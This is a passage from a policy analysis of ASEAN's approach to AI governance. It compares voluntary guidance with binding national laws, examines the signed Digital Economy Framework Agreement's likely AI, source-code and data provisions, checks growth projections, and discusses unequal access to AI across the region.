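Politics is a bigger obstacle to a regional law. ASEAN includes liberal democracies and one-party communist states, and Thailand has laws against criticising its monarchy. A binding rule on harmful AI content would have to define "harmful" in a way that all eleven governments accept, and the result might be very vague or help censors. This objection is much weaker for rules on lending, because a democracy and a one-party state can both require a bank to explain why it refused a loan.

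Voluntary guidance is also easier to change. Simon Chesterman, an expert on AI at the National University of Singapore, told DW that smaller countries want to avoid rules that might "constrain innovation or drive it elsewhere". Business representatives at the June 2024 meeting preferred broad principles to detailed instructions, and ASEAN's bulletin cites the GDPR as proof that principles work. Because the GDPR is a binding law with heavy fines, the example supports flexible laws and undermines the case for voluntary guidance.

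Critics of the voluntary approach worry most about the people AI harms. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher in Singapore, thinks gaps in the law invite abuse and make disputes over AI harder to settle. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025) accepts voluntary rules as a sensible start for unequal countries, but wants binding rules to follow once a country is ready, with Singapore in the lead.

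The lack of a remedy is a fair criticism of the Guide, but people in the region sometimes have one under national law. Trajano describes an Indonesian law that makes the operator of an AI system liable unless the operator can prove that the user was negligent, and Philippine rules that require people's consent before a system processes their personal data automatically. People's protection therefore depends heavily on which country they live in.

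According to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, voluntary guidance could let the region fragment, with some members following the EU and others the United States or China. The analysis proposes a regional review of whether governments put the principles into practice. This would be a good idea even if members passed binding laws, because a small exporter could find eleven different laws harder to deal with than eleven versions of the same advice.

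Ngo Di Lan, of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, fears that others will write the rules if ASEAN does not act soon. In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* (2024), he called for talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, especially military uses. Even with a treaty, a company in Hanoi that sells recruitment software to German employers would have to follow the EU AI Act. But a common position would give ASEAN more weight in negotiations, for instance if it wanted the EU to recognise tests carried out in Southeast Asia.

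DEFA weakens the obvious objection to Ngo, that members would never agree, because it shows they can conclude a binding treaty. However, governments are more willing to give up freedom for trade than to accept limits on their weapons.

### The contrast is weakening

Several members are no longer waiting for ASEAN. Woo and Yeoh, who work for a Malaysian technology policy centre, write in *The Balancing Act* that Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and is the first binding AI law in the region. They describe it as a mixture of the EU's emphasis on regulation and the more innovation-led approaches of South Korea and Japan. Six months before the law took effect, Trajano wrote that no member had a binding AI law.

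By July 2026 Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines were also working on AI laws, some stricter than others. Malaysia's bill would classify systems by risk, assign responsibility at each stage of a system's life and set up structured incident reporting. Woo and Yeoh expected it to reach parliament in 2026. They saw no sign of a binding law in Singapore, which Trajano wants to take the lead.

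Thailand has borrowed most openly from the EU. Trajano describes a draft decree, inspired by the EU AI Act, that would require operators to register high-risk systems with the government, ban some uses, and penalize violators. A second Thai draft would lower barriers to innovation. If the first draft became law, companies in Thailand would face obligations closer to those in the EU than to anything in the ASEAN Guide.

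The Philippines once wanted binding AI rules for the whole region. In January 2024, Martin Romualdez, then speaker of its House of Representatives, said Manila wanted ASEAN to adopt a framework similar to its own draft legislation and might pursue this when it chaired ASEAN in 2026, according to DW. In July 2026, however, Kao described a different project of the Philippine chair, a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses use AI.

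ASEAN's regional rules on AI governance are still voluntary, but a growing number of companies will have to obey national ones, and the EU has postponed its most demanding requirements. The difference between ASEAN's voluntary approach and the EU's binding one was therefore much clearer in 2023 than it is in December 2026.

Kao's warning that AI becomes harder to steer the longer it develops without "universal rules" also fits badly with a purely voluntary approach. In *Remarks*, Kao (2026) did not say whether such rules should be binding. Companies could ignore advisory rules that were expensive to follow, which would leave AI no easier to steer. If the rules were binding, ASEAN's members would have to accept global obligations of a kind they have so far declined to impose on one another. Universal rules would also leave less room for the "uniquely Southeast Asian" approach he had asked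 for eight months earlier, unless they set a minimum and left the rest to each region.

### Closer to China?

Kao has been more specific about cooperation with China. In *Keynote Speech*, Kao (2025) welcomed a new China-ASEAN AI Centre and a digital academy to train workers and small firms. On 24 May 2026 he was in Beijing for the opening of the China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center, which is meant to showcase AI products and train ASEAN officials, company employees and students.

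In *Opening Remarks*, Kao (2026) said that "we must move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on using AI at scale. Less than two months later, he warned about the lack of universal rules. The two statements are compatible if he meant that ASEAN has enough principles and now needs to apply them. But its members had barely begun to apply those principles, and an industrial audience could easily have taken his remark as permission to worry less about governance.

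Kao also said ASEAN AI SAFE could support cooperation on regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. This is an odd role for a regional safety network. The sandboxes would test whether AI models comply with the rules and help develop a governance framework reflecting "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". Kao did not explain which rules he meant. ASEAN has no binding rules for AI models, so the tests would have to use national laws, voluntary standards or rules that ASEAN and China had not yet written.

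In Shanghai that July, Kao proposed closer coordination with China on standards, training, and "cross-border data and safety norms". He argued that the partnership could help a "broader coalition", not only the largest powers, shape AI governance. But China is one of the largest powers, so while the partnership may give ASEAN more influence, it is hardly evidence that the largest powers are not in charge.

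Shared standards could matter more than the speeches suggest, because even a voluntary standard can be hard to abandon. Once ministries have bought systems built to a Chinese standard and trained their staff on them, switching to a European one is expensive. China also has a lot to offer as ASEAN's largest trading partner, and in Beijing Kao spoke of cooperation on cheap language models adapted to the region's needs.

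Kao has not clearly taken China's side. He praised China most warmly in speeches he gave there, where his hosts could expect it, and he made no comparable proposal in the Kuala Lumpur speech. He has also promoted cooperation on AI with Britain, as Bernama reported, and opened a workshop on AI safety for American companies and regional policymakers, according to ASEAN (2025).

In 2024 LSE concluded that ASEAN was not picking sides. Voluntary guidance makes this easier, because a government can follow the Guide and still buy Chinese systems, use American models and sell software to Europe. Staying neutral becomes harder when the partners' requirements conflict, for example if one demands access to data that another forbids a company to share. The Guide does not explain how to resolve such conflicts, so each government would decide for itself, and those most dependent on a single partner would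 have the least choice.

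## What does the digital economy agreement change, and for whom?

DEFA is a binding treaty, unlike the ASEAN Guide, and one of its main subjects is how companies may move data between countries. ASEAN launched the negotiations on 3 September 2023, as Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry announced in *ASEAN launches negotiations on ASEAN DEFA and bolsters regional economic integration* (2023). On 7 May 2026, ministers told their senior economic officials to settle the remaining disputes. The officials did so in Manila on 27–29 May, according to their chairperson's statement (ASEAN, 2026). Ministers signed the treaty on 14 November, and President Marcos handed it to Kao the next day, as Nuval (2026) reported in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*.

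DEFA is due to enter into force 180 days after the signing, according to Ranosa-Joshi (2026) in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. That would be 13 May 2027. DEFA will replace a 2019 ASEAN agreement on electronic commerce.

The date may be too early for some members. In March 2026, BusinessWorld reported a Philippine official as saying that each country would put the treaty through its own approval process after the signing, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The 2019 agreement did not take effect until December 2021.

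### Kao's case for the treaty

Kao argued for DEFA in a World Economic Forum article, *Why ASEAN's new Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a game-changer*, in May 2025, a year before the talks ended. He writes that some members lead in digital finance while others are still building basic systems, and that each has its own rules. He argues that common rules would make cross-border trade cheaper and help micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) sell abroad. By his figures, MSMEs make up 97 per cent of ASEAN's businesses and provide 85 per cent of its jobs.

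The reasoning is sound for a small firm that wants to export, since, unlike a large competitor, it can't pay lawyers in every capital. But the 97 per cent includes noodle stalls and hairdressers, who have little use for an electronic customs form, so the number of MSMEs is a poor guide to how many will gain.

Kao also notes that the investment companies announced in communication, data processing and hosting services rose from an annual average of $777 million in 2015 to $4.4 billion in 2024. He expects DEFA to speed up this growth, and it may, but the increase he cites happened without it.

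Kao calls DEFA the world's first binding, region-wide agreement devoted to the digital economy. He contrasts it with digital provisions inside broader trade deals and cites the EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement, a poor example because it is also a separate treaty about digital trade. DEFA is unusual mainly because it covers a whole region.

The article barely mentions AI. Kao lists it in his opening sentence among the technologies changing the world economy, and later promises "forward-looking cooperation on emerging technologies". He does not present DEFA to the Forum's readers as protection against AI agents that act without human oversight, the danger he raised in his first Shanghai speech in July 2025.

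### Who can use it first?

According to the senior officials' statement, DEFA covers areas including digital trade, e-commerce, data governance and privacy, digital identity, electronic payments, online safety, competition policy, AI and the movement of skilled workers. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, expects the first projects to involve payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*).

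Suppose a weaving workshop in rural Cambodia wants to sell scarves to a shop in Penang, Malaysia. The shop owner has to check that the workshop exists, pay it through a bank that charges for the transfer, and wait while both sides fill in customs papers. A digital business identity would let her check the workshop in minutes. A link between the two countries' payment systems could make the transfer cheaper, and electronic documents would cut some of the paperwork.

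All of this works only if both Cambodia and Malaysia take part, and they might join at different times. DEFA lets members that are ready start a project while others join later. Gan gave the example of a few countries agreeing to let data flow between them in one sector, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. He said this would keep ASEAN from having to move at the pace of its slowest member.

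The arrangement eases the delays that consensus causes, but if Thailand and Malaysia connect their systems first, Thai weavers can supply the shop in Penang more cheaply, and the Cambodian workshop may lose the shop as a customer. Kao's promise that all members can share in the benefits, whatever their stage of development, therefore depends on how quickly the latecomers catch up. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar will probably need money and trained officials as well as the option to join later.

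Exceptions could weaken the treaty further. Before the signing, JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted "highly uneven" implementation. It expected the data rules to resemble those in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade pact, which let a government restrict data flows for a legitimate public purpose and decide for itself whether the restriction is necessary. An exception like that lets a government choose how far to follow a rule that is formally binding.

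### Does DEFA make any AI safety rule binding?

The wording of the AI article was not public when ministers signed the agreement. Singapore's trade ministry had said the text would be released at the signing, but it was still unpublished on 15 November, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Readers can only infer governments' obligations under the article from the negotiating mandate and officials' descriptions.

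These point to cooperation. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) puts AI under the heading "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aims to set up mechanisms for regulatory cooperation so that standards and regulations keep up with new technology. Kao used similar language in 2025, and the officials who concluded the talks mentioned AI only as an example of an emerging technology. Cepeda writes that DEFA establishes "common rules" on a list of subjects that includes AI, but her article describes no rule on AI, and such a rule could require as little as exchanging information.

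Earlier agreements suggest what the article may look like. In its suggestions for the draft text, the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European companies in the region, advised negotiators to draw on several existing treaties, including the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement that Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020. In that agreement, the three governments promise to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI, which a government can do by publishing a guide and holding a workshop.

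A legally binding treaty can still require very little on a particular subject. If the AI article follows the mandate, a government might break it by refusing to take part in joint work on standards, but would not break it by letting a bank use an untested loan system. The bank itself would have no new duties. DEFA therefore very likely makes no AI safety rule binding and leaves ASEAN's detailed safety advice in the voluntary guides.

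*Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a 2025 policy brief by Hilmy Priliadi of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, recommended including AI commitments in DEFA. Priliadi found that only six ASEAN members had an explicit AI strategy, which would have made it harder for negotiators to agree on firm duties. Analysts quoted in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) thought DEFA should be judged mainly by whether members could respond to the risks of AI and other new technologies.

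Cooperation could still be useful. If members agreed on how to test a medical chatbot, a company in Manila could test its product once and show the result to regulators in Bangkok and Hanoi. This would help only if those regulators asked for such tests, and DEFA probably doesn't require them to.

### Could it limit what governments do about AI?

The parts of DEFA that are not about AI may affect AI regulation more than the AI article does. Trade agreements often forbid governments from making companies hand over a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, in order to sell the program in the country. Companies want this protection because a government might pass their secrets to a local rival. But a regulator may need the code to find out why a system harmed somebody.

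During the DEFA negotiations, campaigners feared that the agreement could stop governments from auditing source code and algorithms in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport (Foundation for Media Alternatives, *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement*). The concern is reasonable. ERIA's *Shaping source code provision in DEFA* explains that courts and auditors may have to examine the code to establish whether a system malfunctioned or broke the law, and that several members already have laws allowing or requiring access for particular purposes. Access also makes it easier for a ministry that buys an AI system to switch suppliers later.

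How serious this is depends on the exceptions. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects source code and the algorithms in it, but lets a regulator see them for a specific investigation or inspection. If DEFA has a similar exception, a central bank could still examine a loan system after customers complained that it refused women unfairly. Otherwise, the lender's foreign supplier could argue that the treaty lets it withhold the code. Even with full access to the code, the regulator would often have to test the system too, because much of a modern system's behaviour comes from numbers it learned from data.

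Some governments require companies to store certain data inside the country, a practice called data localisation. In June 2026 Wired-Gov, a British site for public-sector news, expected DEFA to ban only "unnecessary" localisation and members to recognise one another's data-protection laws. These changes would make it easier for AI developers to combine hospital records or shop sales from several countries into one training set, which might give small countries systems that work better for their people. But unless recognition came with strict conditions, the privacy of the people in those records would depend on the weakest privacy law among the countries that received them.

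Nobody outside the negotiations could check which version ministers had chosen. Liang (2026) reported in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* that civil-society groups asked ASEAN in September 2026 to release the text and strengthen protection for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate. Labour groups criticised the lack of transparency again when ministers signed, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* news page. Governments commonly negotiate trade deals in private so that they can make concessions, but that reason no longer applied once the bargaining ended in May. Publishing the text then would have given the public more than five months to object before the signing.

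### Where do the growth figures come from?

Kao has said that AI could raise the region's GDP by 10 to 18 per cent. The consulting firm Kearney published that range in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Priliadi repeats it alongside a forecast that ASEAN's AI market will reach $30.3 billion by 2030. Both figures can be right because the first measures what people produce with AI and the second what they pay for it. But the gap between them is so wide that nearly all the projected gain must come from companies using AI well, which is hard to predict.

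Another of Kao's figures, $270 billion, comes from a Google report. ASEAN's economy is worth roughly $4 trillion a year, so this would be about 7 per cent of it, below Kearney's range. The estimates may cover different years or kinds of benefit. Google sells AI and Kearney sells advice on using it, so neither has much reason to be cautious.

For DEFA, Kao relies on a projection that the region's digital economy could reach $2 trillion by 2030. The figure comes from the DEFA Study, an eight-month project to prepare for the negotiations, summarized in ASEAN (2024). Because the study was finished before the talks began, it estimates the effect of a treaty that had not yet been written and does not account for any exceptions governments added later.

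Kao writes that DEFA could "double" the digital economy to $2 trillion. In their statement, senior officials expected the digital economy to reach about $1 trillion in 2030 on current trends and $2 trillion with DEFA, so the doubling is relative to that forecast, not to its present size. Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the consulting firm Bain, in a late-2026 report that Cepeda cites, put the digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and at more than $1 trillion only by 2035.

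The two projections may not measure the same thing. Google, Temasek and Bain mostly add up what customers spend through online platforms, on shopping, travel, food delivery and the like. The officials do not define "digital economy" in their statement, and a broader definition that included business software or data centres would produce a larger total. If both did measure the same thing, the digital economy would have to grow at these rates from $368 billion:

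| Projection | Target | Growth needed each year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Temasek and Bain | $1 trillion in 2035 | about 12% |
| DEFA Study, current trends | $1 trillion in 2030 | about 28% |
| DEFA Study, with DEFA | $2 trillion in 2030 | about 53% |

The last rate comes from dividing 2,000 by 368, which gives 5.4, and taking the fourth root for the four years from 2026 to 2030. Google, Temasek and Bain expect growth of 17 per cent in 2026. Four more years at that pace would bring the total to about $690 billion.

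On that assumption, $2 trillion by 2030 is out of reach. DEFA will not take effect until May 2027 at the earliest, and its first projects will involve only the members that are ready. Even on a broader definition the target looks doubtful, because a treaty that removes some obstacles to trade would have to double the whole digital economy in three and a half years. The Nation's *ASEAN concludes DEFA talks to boost digital trade by 30% by 2030* (2026) gives a much more modest projection, that DEFA could raise the value of digital trade by up to 30 per cent by 2030. Trade is the part of the digital economy that DEFA affects most directly, so it would be odd if trade grew by 30 per cent while the whole doubled.

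DEFA would be useful even if the digital economy reached only $700 billion, because it would save the shop in Penang time and money.

### Who could be left behind?

Kao also argues that AI may widen inequality. In his speeches he mentions poor access in rural areas, the cost of the technology, the gap between men and women, the shortage of data in local languages, and the countries that have no part in global talks on AI.

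ASEAN's mobile penetration rate of 136 per cent, which Kao takes in his own article as a sign that the region is "hyperconnected", could hide the first of these problems. The rate counts subscriptions, so a trader in Bangkok with three SIM cards and two villagers with none average out to 100 per cent. Kao does add that connectivity alone isn't enough.

AI models break text into small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge businesses by the token. Text in languages that are rare in the training data, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, often breaks into many more tokens than the same text in English. A company in Vientiane may therefore pay more for a chatbot to answer a question in Lao than a company in London pays for the same question in English, and the answer may be worse.

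DEFA could help with some of this. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, a chapter of its review of digital trade in the region, describes open trade as a key enabler of AI adoption. Most Southeast Asian companies have to buy AI and the computing power to run it from abroad, so barriers to imported digital services or data flows make AI more expensive for them. The OECD also finds that members' readiness for AI is uneven. Cheaper imports mainly help companies that already have reliable internet and staff who know what to buy, so freer trade could increase AI use everywhere and still widen the gap between Singapore and Laos.

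Kao's main remedy for the lack of skills is training. AI Ready ASEAN, which the ASEAN Foundation runs with money from Google's charitable arm, Google.org, aims to reach 5.5 million people, a large number for one programme but less than 1 per cent of the region's 680 million. Google.org gave $5 million, or about 90 cents per person, which can pay for a short online course but hardly for teaching a farmer to judge whether a chatbot's advice on pesticides is safe. The number of people who take a course also doesn't show what they learned. A better test would be whether they still use AI six months later and can spot its mistakes, though Google has less commercial interest in their spotting mistakes than in their continued use.

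Kao cites Project SEALD as a response to the shortage of language data. In this project, Google and the national programme AI Singapore collect text in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore uses such data for SEA-LION, its family of language models for the region. The project fills a need, but it began with Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Filipino and Burmese. Indonesian and Thai have tens of millions of speakers online and would probably have attracted developers anyway. Public money would do more good if it were spent on Khmer and Lao, which have small markets.

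Neither programme is aimed at the gender gap. Kao writes that DEFA "creates new pathways" for women entrepreneurs and rural innovators, and mentions provisions on skills and digital literacy. He does not explain how these would reach a woman who shares her husband's phone. Women like her are also missing from the data, so a bank that relies on a model is more likely to misjudge them.

Kao complained in Kuala Lumpur that countries were being excluded from global talks, a problem that training cannot solve. An invitation would help, but a government without an AI strategy would have little to propose. When Priliadi wrote, ASEAN had ten members, and four of them had no AI strategy.

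The Philippine chair planned for leaders to adopt a declaration on MSMEs' use of AI at the November summit, but it is unclear whether they did. Such a declaration would normally be a political promise without legal force, so its value would depend on what governments paid for afterwards. A practical start would be the grants and temporary tax breaks that Fong suggested for small firms that follow the ASEAN Guide. They could cover the cost of a trial for the weaving workshop, whose owner may reasonably hesitate to spend a month's profit on software she has never used.
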